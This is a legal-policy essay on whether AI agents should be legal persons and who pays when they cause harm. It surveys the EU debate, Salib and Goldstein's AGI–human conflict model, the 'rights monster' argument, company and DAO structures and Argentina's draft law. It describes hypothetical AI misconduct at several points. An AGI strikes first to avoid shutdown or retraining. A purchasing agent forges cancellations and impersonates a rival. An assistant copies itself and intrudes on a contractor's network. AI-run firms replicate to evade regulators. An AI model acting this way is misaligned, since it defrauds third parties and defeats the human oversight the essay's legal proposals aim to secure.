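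In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing kind of personhood fitted, because treating robots like natural persons would give them human rights, and companies and trusts have human beings who direct them. In 2019, a group of experts advising the Commission concluded that the new status was unnecessary, because existing persons were generally responsible for the risks that led to harm. They added that an electronic person's liability would mean little unless it had assets of its own. The Parliament dropped the idea in 2020, when it stated in a new resolution that AI systems did not need legal personality.

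*Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) links this retreat to a fear of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else would bear the losses. Developers who could blame a legally recognised AI system would have less reason to test it. Baeyaert points out that legislatures can impose strict or vicarious liability without making the software a person, but would still allow limited recognition in some fields if humans remained ultimately liable.

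### Rights as a reason to cooperate

The European proposal was about compensation. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, instead want to prevent a catastrophic conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI systems that match or surpass humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long-term plans. Their argument doesn't depend on whether such systems are conscious.

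One argument for this view starts from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds an AGI pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AGI will want to prevent both, because either would stop it from achieving its goals. Each side knows what the other wants, so each has a reason to strike first.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose, for illustration, that each side scores 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 4 and the victim 0. Attacking a peaceful opponent therefore scores 4 instead of 3, and attacking an aggressive one scores 1 instead of 0. So both sides attack and score 1 each.

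Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by letting AGIs make contracts, own property and sue for torts. Humans might then provide computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Neither side could enforce a single promise of peace, because no victim would be left to sue after a breach, but courts could enforce millions of small bargains. If future trade were worth an extra 5 to each side, and an attack would end it, each side would get 8 from lasting peace and 4 from a surprise attack.

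With these numbers, trade gives each side a reason to keep the peace if it expects the other to do so, but attack is still the best response to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would not remove every route to catastrophe. They expect humans to have something to sell for a long time, because even an AI system that is better at every task may gain by paying humans to do the less valuable ones.

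They reject two simpler reforms. A right not to be switched off would benefit AGIs but leave humans worse off, and humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful. Legal duties alone would not deter an AGI that already expected its owner to switch it off. But once an AGI had property and contracts, it would have something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence.

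The point about deterrence can also apply to the purchasing agent, though it is a much more modest system. Losing its $200,000 would make it harder for the agent to buy stock, so an agent that planned ahead might avoid forgery to keep the money. That incentive would disappear if the agent expected the wholesaler to refill the account the next morning. The property would therefore have to be the agent's own in a fairly strong sense, and a court would have to be able to stop anyone from replacing the money it lost.

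### Handing out rights and duties piece by piece

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give an AI system in a particular setting, rather than what the system really is. Like Kurki, they regard personhood as a bundle, and they suggest combinations such as "sanctionability without suffrage", in which a court could punish an AI agent that had no vote.

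Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They compare it to a ship that a court can seize and sell when the owner is out of reach. For this to work with software, the agent needs what they call an address, a stable identity that lets people find it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it.

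A registrar could provide that identity. Before an agent did business, the registrar would check its code and any human operator, and might require a deposit. If the agent caused harm, a court could take the deposit and cancel the registration. Companies that run the underlying AI models would then refuse to serve it. An alternative system would register an agent by its relationships, such as who supervises it and which organisation it belongs to. A supervisor who failed to watch the agent could then also face a penalty.

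Leibo and colleagues recognise that software can escape penalties more easily than people. A punished agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed business may reopen it under a new name. They suggest recording which agent created which, and putting new agents from a punished operator on probation.

Requiring a human or company to answer for every agent would be simpler. Proponents of personhood consider this insufficient because the owner may die, hide behind anonymous companies, or argue that they could not foresee what the agent did. A legislature could address the last problem without personhood by making the owner strictly liable. The other two are more serious. But the proposed penalties also depend on existing companies, which would have to refuse service to unregistered agents. Anyone can download some capable models and run them on their own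 computers, where no such company could enforce the ban.

### A fictional person or a legal identity

A legislature that wanted to make an AI system a person would have to choose between the two kinds of legal person that Alexander and colleagues distinguish, fictional and natural. They call recognition as a natural person "legal identity". The choice matters most when someone wants to take rights away. A court can dissolve a fictional person such as a company, or disregard it and hold the people behind it liable, if there is a good enough reason. Legal identity brings rights that governments cannot withdraw in this way, such as the rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

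Fictional personhood has several advantages. It would allow an entity connected with an AI system to own property, make contracts and appear in court. It might also help with safety. In one experiment, researchers offered the AI model Claude donations to a charity of its choice as an incentive, and such offers would be easier to honour if Claude could hold assets. Legislators could select only the rights and duties that served a purpose. One AI system may run on servers in several countries and change with every update, so it is hard to say whether the system in court is the one that caused the harm. Legislators could avoid this problem by requiring a founding document that states which software, hardware and outputs the new person is responsible for.

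Alexander and colleagues also identify three drawbacks, which they call the non-identity, derogability and wrong-rights problems. The non-identity problem is that a fictional person is a set of legal relations, while an AI system physically exists. They compare the system to a grandfather who owns an art-supply business. A court can dissolve the business but not the grandfather. If the law created a company-like person for an AI system, the system would still be an object with no rights, not even the right to control the new person. The derogability problem is that a government could withdraw a fictional person's rights. The wrong-rights problem is that a company's rights are a poor match for a robot that people want to treat as a companion.

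For these reasons, they tentatively favour legal identity for some future systems that closely resemble humans, but would continue to treat current systems as objects. But their three objections have little force in a claim for damages. They acknowledge that a fictional person for Claude could work much like a subsidiary of its developer, Anthropic, if the aim were only to provide a defendant. The rival view requires a defendant with money, whether or not the purchasing agent has dignity or a companion's rights, and a subsidiary may have very little money.

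### Persons who cannot pay or suffer punishment

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personhood in 2017. They accepted that legislatures have the power to make software a legal person, but thought it would be a mistake. People could arrange for the AI system to owe debts they would otherwise owe themselves. The system could also violate other people's rights and have no assets for a court to take. Punishing a company can affect the people who own and run it, but a punishment that affected only the software might not matter to anyone.

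International organisations offer a precedent. The International Tin Council, whose members were mostly governments, borrowed money and bought tin to support the price. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989, the House of Lords held that the council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts. The creditors later settled with the governments for part of what they had lost. The council's separate personality kept them from recovering in full, even though they had known whom they were lending to and its members included some of the world's richest governments.

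Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, fears that talk of robot rights will protect the companies that make AI systems. On this view, such rights would resemble corporate rights more than human rights and would mostly increase the power of people who already have capital.

*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) gives examples of companies seeking this kind of protection without any personhood law. After a fourteen-year-old boy killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had talked to for months. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product liability did not apply because it provided a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. OpenAI also relied on free speech in a case about a sixteen-year-old's suicide,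 and stated that it offered ChatGPT "as is".

These defences do not strictly require the chatbot to be a person, since the first relies on the rights of human listeners. But they resemble the conduct Dewey criticised when he complained that corporations had it "both ways". A company that already claims constitutional protection for its software's words while disclaiming responsibility for their accuracy would have a stronger argument if the software were a person with its own liability.

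### Hoel and Aguirre's "rights monster"

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, worry less about unpaid debts than about humans losing control. They argue that current AI systems do not qualify for the rights of natural persons, because those rights depend on a unified consciousness that lasts over time. They also conclude that granting AI systems juristic personhood, the kind companies have, would start a slippery slope.

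The main example is a company run by software with no human in charge. It would automatically have a company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections in the United States, but there would be nobody a court could imprison. If breaking a rule would earn $1 million and carry a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million fine, the expected fine would be $500,000, so a company that considers only money would break the rule. The chance of prison might deter a human director.

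Enforcement would be even harder if AI-run companies copied themselves. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario from the paper in which thousands of these companies register in the Marshall Islands. When regulators pursue one, the group files lawsuits, moves the assets to sister companies and sets up new companies. Prosecutors looking for evidence of intent might have to search millions or billions of documents of machine reasoning, some of which humans cannot read.

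*Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) gives reasons to expect that limited rights for AI systems would not stay limited. Rights are a form of freedom from control, and AI systems, unlike companies, seem human to many people and can argue for more rights themselves. If they ever got the vote, they could outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

The history of companies gives this argument some support. In 2010, long after American courts first treated corporations as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, the Supreme Court recognised their right to political spending, and in 2014 it recognised a right of closely held companies to religious exercise. But corporations still cannot vote, so granting some rights does not inevitably lead to granting all of them. The point about prison applies only when no human is in charge. Managers at the wholesaler could still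 go to prison for their own crimes even if the purchasing agent were a legal person.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control AI systems, and that AI agents be registered and make decisions that a court can read. Markovic writes that they would require every company to have an identifiable human with real control over it, but that they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to play that role.

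### Duties without rights, and rights with an off-switch

One reply to the critics is that a legislature could give AI agents duties but no rights. O'Keefe's "legal actors" would have this status, which would avoid giving software a claim to vote, speak or keep running. But Kurki's point that tort liability presupposes property still applies, and an agent with nothing to lose would have little reason to obey. If a duty is supposed to produce compensation, the agent therefore needs at least a right to hold money, or another person must be required to pay.

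Critics such as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio worry that an AI system with rights could resist shutdown in court. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that American law would allow a compulsory off-switch even for a future system that had the same right to continued existence as a natural person. Courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and governments can restrict a person's freedom if they follow a fair procedure.

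Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between suspending an AI system and deleting it. An operator can stop a system, store its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and current state, and restart it after a safety review. This would take much less from the system than deletion. They accept that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They add that an AI system with legal protection might cooperate with a shutdown that an unprotected one would resist.

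This is a good answer to the claim that rights and an off-switch are incompatible, but a less complete answer to Hoel and Aguirre's fear that AI systems would use their first rights to campaign for more, because a legislature that created the off-switch could later restrict its use. An off-switch also does not compensate anyone. If the wholesaler suspended its purchasing agent after the forgeries, the rival would still have lost $6 million.

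### Lawmakers who have ruled it out

Some American states have already legislated against legal personhood for AI. Idaho prohibited it in 2022, in a statute that also covers animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of "person" in 2023. In 2024 Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather, among other things. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with explicit prohibitions in 2026.

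Other legislators have proposed similar laws. In September 2026, the Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill that would deny AI legal personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). An Ohio bill from 2025 would go further by making an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes.

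In Idaho, a wholesaler could not argue in court that its agent is a separate person, but the ban, like California's statute, does not give the rival a new ground for suing. A rule like Ohio's would address that problem directly. The bans also leave some doubt about partial personhood. If personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, a judge in Utah might have to decide whether an AI agent with a single legal duty counts as a legal person. Markovic notes that a ban on AI personhood may not prevent software from running an ordinary company.

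The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reforms in England and Wales, has left open whether AI should have separate legal personality. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) considers the idea because AI systems without legal personality cannot be sued or prosecuted. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports the Commission's concern that victims may struggle to get compensation when an autonomous system's decision cannot easily be traced to a developer or user.

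The Law Commission called personality a "perhaps radical" option and doubted that any current system was advanced enough for it, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. It expected lawmakers to consider the option more if the technology progressed quickly. It added that different kinds of legal person can have different rights and obligations, and that an AI system with owners would probably need its own set.

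### What the rival could collect from the agent

If a legislature made the purchasing agent a legal person and gave it ownership of its $200,000 account, the rival could sue the agent by its registration number, without first working out which of three firms to blame. A court could order the agent to hand over its records, which might show how it had planned the forgeries. The rival would win, but the $200,000 would cover only about 3 per cent of its loss.

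The wholesaler might not mind. If the scarce stock earned it an extra $1 million, it could lose everything it had put into the agent's account and still be $800,000 better off. It could then fund another agent.

Compulsory insurance would help, as Solum and the European Parliament both recognised. If the yearly chance of such a deception were one in fifty, full cover for a $6 million loss would probably cost more than $120,000 a year, which the wholesaler would have to pay. A legislature could require the wholesaler to buy the same insurance for itself. Making the agent the insured person could weaken the cover, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured person intended, and the insurer could argue that the agent had deceived the suppliers on purpose. If the wholesaler were the insured, it could reply that it had not intended any deception.

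The wholesaler could still be liable if the agent were a legal person. Alexander and colleagues point out that employers can be liable for their employees, and parents for their children, although employees and children are persons. Personhood might even remove the obstacle to vicarious liability that O'Keefe identified. The rival could collect the full $6 million if a statute made the wholesaler liable alongside the agent, but only what the agent's account and any insurance could cover if the statute made the agent liable instead.

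The agent's legal personality adds little in the first case, since nearly all of the payment for the claim comes from the wholesaler's money. It would matter more if the wholesaler had dissolved years earlier and the agent had kept trading by itself. The $200,000 might be the only money left, and the rival would benefit from a law that let it claim against the agent directly.

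## The view that an AI agent should act through a company

An AI agent does not need to become a legal person to trade with money of its own, because it can act through a company, which is already a legal person. The wholesaler could form a subsidiary, put the $200,000 in its bank account and let the purchasing agent decide what it buys. The subsidiary would own the money, make the contracts and owe any damages, and the agent would have no legal rights or duties.

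Supporters like this view partly because companies are familiar. Public registers list them, courts know how to handle lawsuits against them, and bankruptcy law settles who gets paid when they fail. Judges also don't have to decide whether software has intentions or dignity. Supporters disagree about how far humans may withdraw from such a company and who pays when its money runs out.

### Bayern's company without members

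The simplest way to let software run a company is to appoint a human director who approves whatever the software recommends. Delaware, where many large American businesses incorporate, requires a corporation's directors to be human, but it can't ensure that they exercise independent judgment.

A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. Its owners, called members, sign an operating agreement that sets out who makes the company's decisions, and American statutes let them decide most of its terms. From 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that people could use this freedom to hand a company over completely to software. According to the summary of his argument in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026), the statutes do not explicitly require human agency.

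Suppose a founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides, within the law. She transfers money, the program, and the computers it runs on to the company. Finally, she resigns. If the company survives her departure, the program controls a legal person that nobody owns.

The founder's resignation is the difficult step because, under a uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern pointed out that this rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The founder could therefore write into the agreement that the company will continue without members.

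Critics of this reading, such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that a court would accept it. The act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is strange to say that one still governs a company with no members. Nobody would be left to amend the agreement, or to complain if the program did not follow it. The 90-day period also seems meant for finding a new member, such as the founder's heir, rather than for letting the company continue without one. Bayern replied that courts should not depart from a statute's text merely because the result is unfamiliar. The founder could also try to avoid the problem by forming two companies and making each the only member of the other. Each would then have a member, although a judge might still object that there was no real owner behind them.

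The wholesaler does not need to win this argument. It wants the profits from its purchasing agent, so it would stop before the last step and remain the company's member. The software would still run the company from day to day.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki objected to the consequences of Bayern's idea, warning, in Brensing's summary, that such "algorithmic entities" would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes, and would weaken democratic control. LoPucki wanted legislators to stop software from setting up companies without adequate human oversight. Brensing thinks laws requiring companies to report their real owners have since dealt with part of the problem. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from this requirement.

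### Decentralised autonomous organisations

Some organisations already leave part of their management to programs. The members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keep its rules and money in programs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. Members usually vote with digital tokens. If a majority votes to pay a contractor, the program sends the money without needing a treasurer's approval. Most of these programs follow fixed rules, so a DAO doesn't have to involve AI, but its members could let an AI agent make proposals or decide how to spend the funds.

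If a DAO does not register as a company, each of its members can be liable for all of its debts, because American law ordinarily treats people who run a business together for profit as partners. After thieves took about $55 million from users of bZx, a cryptocurrency lending service that a DAO had taken over, some of the victims sued. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed them to argue that people who held the DAO's tokens were partners.

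Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets a DAO register as an LLC, which protects its members from such claims. The founding document can let either the members or an algorithm manage the organisation. The organisation needs a registered agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers, and under the 2021 law it dissolves if it takes no action for a year. In 2024 the state added a separate form for non-profit groups with at least 100 members.

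The Marshall Islands followed in 2022. For-profit and nonprofit DAOs can register there as LLCs if they have a local representative. People who hold a large share of the voting rights must identify themselves.

These laws resolve one doubt about Bayern's argument, since a legislature has now said that an algorithm may manage a company, but they don't make the algorithm a legal person. They also do little for the victims of a DAO, who lose the chance to sue its members as partners and can instead sue a company that may own very little.

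### The A-corp

A company's entry in a register does not show which software acted for it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, Institute for Law & AI, March 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection. It is also unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one actor or eighteen.

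Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity links an AI agent's act to a human principal, much as banks must know which customer is behind a payment. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with consistent goals. In the purchasing case, the rival could use thin identity to trace the forged messages to the wholesaler. A court could use thick identity to determine whether the software that wrote them is the same agent that is placing orders today, and so whether taking that agent's money would penalise the right one.

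Proponents of this view think thin identity is not enough because owners cannot watch everything their agents do. If a capable agent can advance its goals by causing harm, it will sometimes do so without telling anyone. A penalty could deter such an agent, but only if the penalty falls on the agent responsible.

The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which AI systems would need to make contracts or spend money on the company's behalf. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on narrower permissions. For example, it might let one subordinate agent spend up to $5,000 on packaging and nothing else.

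The certificate supplies thin identity, because every signed act can be traced to a company and every A-corp must have identifiable human owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop on its own. AI agents need resources to achieve their goals, and an agent that shares control of an A-corp with agents that have different goals may have its resources wasted, so it has a reason to share control only with agents that share its goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will tend to fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents and to respond to the threat of damages. Salib and Goldstein had already argued that property would give AI systems something to lose, and the A-corp would hold that property where a court could find it.

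An owner could remove the incentive by refilling the account after every judgment, as under Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough businesses to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they also consider making A-corps compulsory.

The certificate works better for contracts than for deception. The purchasing agent did not sign the forged cancellations in the wholesaler's name, because it was pretending to work for the rival. If only certified acts legally counted as acts of the A-corp, the forged cancellations would not count. Legislators would need a separate rule for harm that an A-corp's agents cause without using the certificate. Certificates could still have prevented this fraud if the rival had been an A-corp and its suppliers had insisted on its certificate, because the purchasing agent could not have produced it.

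The human owners would be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. This is close to the negligence rule, so the wholesaler could again argue that nobody would have expected its agent to impersonate anyone.

### A human-controlled company above the AI's company

Brensing, an independent researcher, proposes two tiers of companies. An AI system would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, such as buying inventory for a warehouse. It would own assets, make contracts and answer lawsuits. People would control a holding company above the operating company, and could take back the AI system's powers if something went wrong.

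Brensing mainly has in mind systems more autonomous than today's. If nobody truly controls what such a system does, holding its owner responsible becomes a formality. Brensing also relies on the precautionary principle, which allows preventive measures before the science is settled if the possible harm is serious or irreversible. The design does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, and humans can undo it. Brensing means it as a middle course between Bayern, who showed what the existing statutes might permit, and LoPucki, who wanted to close the gap. A pilot project using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

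Brensing describes a similar proposal that Okuno and Okuno made in 2025. One master company would administer an AI model, and each use of the model would belong to a legally separate "series" with its own assets and debts. A disaster in one series would not reduce the money in the others. That is attractive for the business, but most of the money the model had earned might be in other series, where a victim could not reach it.

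Brensing's design raises the same question about who pays. Brensing lists ultimate human liability, through the holding company, among the safeguards, but under ordinary company law a parent company does not owe its subsidiary's debts. Suppose the holding company has $3 million and the operating company has $200,000. The rival can collect $3.2 million if the holding company has promised to cover the operating company's liabilities, but only $200,000 without that promise or a statute to the same effect. Even with the promise, the holding company's owners would normally lose only what they had invested.

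### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

In May 2026 the Argentine government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. President Javier Milei presented it as a way to create "non-human corporations". Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, describes these as entities that would be run by AI agents or robots, could sign contracts and hold assets, and would not need human shareholders.

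The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, contains two separate arrangements that are easy to confuse. Article 14 deals with the "automated company" (*sociedad automatizada*). A company of any type qualifies if AI agents or autonomous algorithms carry on its business and its ordinary operations need no human staff. It must declare this in its founding document and include "Automatizada" in its name.

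Under the same article, an automated company is liable with its own assets for harm its AI agents cause to others. The article does not require any human to supervise the agents or pay if the company cannot. Elsewhere, the draft limits the members' liability to the contributions they have promised. A court could set aside the company's separate personality if someone used it to break the law or defeat other people's rights, even without proof of intent to defraud. Under the draft, judges must apply this exception narrowly.

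Articles 258 to 265 of the draft create a special type of company for DAOs and require one or more human beings to represent the DAO in dealings with outsiders. Their names go into the public register. But a representative who signs for a company need not make its decisions. The DAO pays for the harm it causes, including harm from steps its program carries out automatically. The representative pays only for intentional wrongdoing, for abusing the position, or for breaking the law or the company's rules or instructions.

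News reports have differed about another human, the promoter, who signs the founding document and sets up the DAO. Stanciuc mentions a promoter with unlimited liability, and according to the article's introduction, the bill "still needs a human on the hook for its debts". Under article 262, the promoter's unlimited liability covers only obligations taken on to form and register the company. After registration, the company takes over those obligations and the promoter is released. For example, a lawyer whom the promoter hired to draft the documents could pursue the promoter for an unpaid bill before registration, but someone whom the DAO defrauded a year later could not use this rule.

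The draft bill gives legal personality only to companies, as the present law does. The software remains something a company uses, even if it makes all the company's decisions. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE, incorrectly states that the bill gives legal personality to AI.

The criticism in that report does not depend on the mistake. Experts told EFE that the bill was an unprecedented leap into the void that would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity". Diario Judicial (2026), an Argentine legal newspaper, considered the hardest problem to be attributing intention and liability, and proving a case, when a business has no human operators. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports other objections about money laundering, state supervision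 and jobs.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reported that he saw no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others. He may be right, but this does not answer the charge of impunity, because an automated company might cause fewer accidents than a competitor with human staff and still leave each of its victims uncompensated.

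In August, after weeks of objections, the government agreed to change the rules on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced on 19 August that these companies would need someone responsible for them. The wording was not final. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) explains that the responsible party could be a human or a legal person. It quotes Bullrich as proposing that the managing body include at least one legal person with the skill to control automated systems. If the final text lets a legal person be the responsible party, an owner could appoint a second company with no assets to answer for the first. The bill had not become law as of late September.

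A rival bill in the lower house (the Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would close this loophole. Every automated company would have to appoint a human resident of Argentina to be responsible for the lawful operation of its software. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, the managers and members who had tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for obligations that arose during it. Larger or riskier companies would have to insure against harm to outsiders, and all automated companies would have to keep records from which a court could reconstruct important automated decisions. If a DAO operated anonymously, the people who had in fact governed it or profited from it would have unlimited liability for its debts.

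### A purchasing company with $200,000

If the wholesaler had put its agent into a subsidiary whose only asset was the $200,000 account, the rival might lose a lawsuit in the United States even against the subsidiary. Fraud and deliberate interference depend on a state of mind, and the subsidiary would have no staff whose state of mind a court could attribute to it.

Article 14 of the Argentine draft would help with that, because it makes an automated company liable for the harm its AI agents cause and does not mention fault or intention. A judge could read it as requiring the rival to prove only the forgeries and the loss. The rival would then have a much stronger claim than under California's statute, but the defendant could pay only $200,000.

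The wholesaler also decides how much money the subsidiary has. It could divide the agent's work among ten companies with $20,000 each, and the rival might then recover only $20,000. It can keep the profits out of the rival's reach too. If a subsidiary buys stock for $15,000 and sells it to the wholesaler for the same price, the wholesaler can resell it for $40,000 and the $25,000 gain never enters the subsidiary's account.

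The rival's best way to hold the wholesaler liable may be through the subsidiary, because a company, unlike a computer program, can be a legal agent. If the subsidiary was buying on the wholesaler's behalf and under its control, the rival could argue that it was the wholesaler's agent and that the wholesaler is liable for its wrongs. Owning a subsidiary is not enough to make it an agent, and a careful wholesaler would have the subsidiary buy in its own name and resell the goods. The rival would then have to persuade a court to disregard the separate company, which courts do only in limited circumstances.

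A legislature could deal with most of this by requiring the wholesaler to guarantee the subsidiary's liabilities or buy $6 million of insurance for it. The rival would be paid in full, and the separate company would still be useful because its accounts and records would show what the agent had done. Naming a responsible human would achieve less. If a manager with savings of $150,000 took the post and proved personally liable, the rival would collect $350,000, though the manager would have a strong reason to read the agent's outgoing messages.

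The company view works better when the people behind an agent have less money than the company would. The florist who rents the same purchasing agent has only $40,000. If the law required the software firm to run its customers' agents through a company that always held at least $200,000, a business harmed by the florist's agent could collect five times as much as from the florist. That advantage would shrink if the same company served thousands of florists and several of their agents caused harm in the same week.

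## The view that the law should look through the AI agent to the people who shaped it

Supporters of the fifth view want courts to identify the people who gave an AI agent its goal or skipped its safety tests. A court can order a purchasing company to pay $200,000 without asking who those people were. Supporters would let judges describe the agent as if it had aims and foresight, but only to find the humans and companies responsible, never to substitute the agent for them.

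### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang call their version of this view Operational Agency. They treat the company as the typical opaque fiction, because someone who sues a company usually cannot reach the people behind it. Courts look past a company only in exceptional cases, but under Operational Agency they would ordinarily investigate harm by looking through the machine. A court would examine the system's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence about the people who built or used it.

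On this view, the goals people give an AI system are evidence of what those people intended. A court would look at the reward function, which scores the system's behaviour during training, and at the examples a developer used to adapt the system to particular work. If a developer rewarded its system for getting around copyright protection, a judge could infer that the developer intended infringement. A goal such as maximising user engagement regardless of the consequences might show only recklessness or negligence. Gervais and Nay would use similar facts to attribute a state of mind to the software, whereas Mukherjee and Chang use them to infer the humans' state of mind.

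An AI agent's predictions are evidence of what the people who shaped it could have foreseen. In one of Mukherjee and Chang's hypothetical examples, a research program logs that copyright infringement is probable and that it is going ahead because its objective has priority. The developer could not then call the infringement unforeseeable, just as a drug company could not disown a side effect that its own trials had predicted. Mukherjee and Chang would also count what a model absorbed from its training data, which goes too far. A large language model's training data covers nearly every kind of fraud, so this standard would make nearly everything foreseeable to its developer. They leave it to the courts to set the limits of this idea.

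The safeguards are evidence of care, so a court would ask whether the developer had tried to break its own system before releasing it, and whether a better filter or a human approval step was feasible. Mukherjee and Chang apply the Learned Hand test of whether a precaution was worth its cost, and suggest that the system's records can show how likely the harm was.

Suppose the software firm had tested the purchasing agent on 1,000 simulated tasks, and the agent had impersonated someone in two of them. A wholesaler that runs 500 such tasks a year should expect one impersonation a year. If one impersonation in fifty leads to a $6 million loss, the expected harm is $120,000 a year, well above the $50,000 cost of having an employee approve the agent's messages. This difference counts against the wholesaler only if it had seen the test results or should have asked for them.

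Mukherjee and Chang divide responsibility using a diagram in which arrows connect people, companies and AI systems. Each arrow stands for a contribution, such as an instruction or a design choice, and the court rates it heavy, moderate or light. In the copyright example, a user innocently asks for a report on market trends, and the program creates other agents that copy protected material. The developer's arrow is heavy because the developer put speed ahead of legal compliance and relied on a blocklist that was easy to evade. The user's arrow is light, especially if the program never revealed that it had created other agents. If the user had told the program to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows would be heavy. The diagram separates the contributions, but two judges could still rate the same arrow differently.

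### The robotaxi that pulled over

Mukherjee and Chang test the method on a real accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi also hit the pedestrian. Its sensors had tracked the pedestrian, but its software classified the event as a side collision and started to pull the car out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

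Because there was no driver to blame, Mukherjee and Chang focus on the link between Cruise and its software, and give it heavy weight. They point out that Cruise later recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and that its competitor Waymo had published a guide stating that its cars would brake to a full stop. They also argue that anyone designing a car should foresee that a person may be under it after a serious collision.

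They may well be right about Cruise, but part of their evidence comes from after the accident. They describe the hazard as "so foreseeable that it became the subject of a federal recall". Cruise filed the recall in November 2023, so it shows what the company learned from the accident, not what it knew beforehand. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence or a defect. Waymo's guide is better evidence that a safer design was possible, although it dates from the month of the accident. The most useful records would be Cruise's design documents and simulations from earlier that year.

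Judges and jurors easily make the same mistake. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the risk in advance thought it should, but more than half of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent in not paying for the precaution.

An AI agent's logs could make this bias worse. If the purchasing agent flags 500 messages a month as possibly misleading and nearly all of them are harmless, staff may reasonably stop reading the warnings. After the forgery, the rival's lawyer will show the court the one warning that mattered, but a fair judge would also want to see the other 499 to understand why staff missed it.

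### Idols, endowments and rivers

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan draws on legal history to reach a similar position. According to the abstract of her 2026 article in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, nonhuman legal persons have acted for two thousand years through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Her examples include the Roman *universitas* (an organised body such as a town), Hindu idols, waqfs (Islamic endowments) and rivers.

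In Indian law, a Hindu deity can own a temple's land, but a human manager looks after it. Courts can step in if the manager betrays the deity's interests. In a 1967 case, the Supreme Court of India allowed a worshipper to sue in a deity's name to recover property that the manager had sold. A waqf, or Islamic endowment, also has a human manager, whom a judge can dismiss for misconduct, although historians disagree about whether classical Islamic law regarded the waqf itself as a person.

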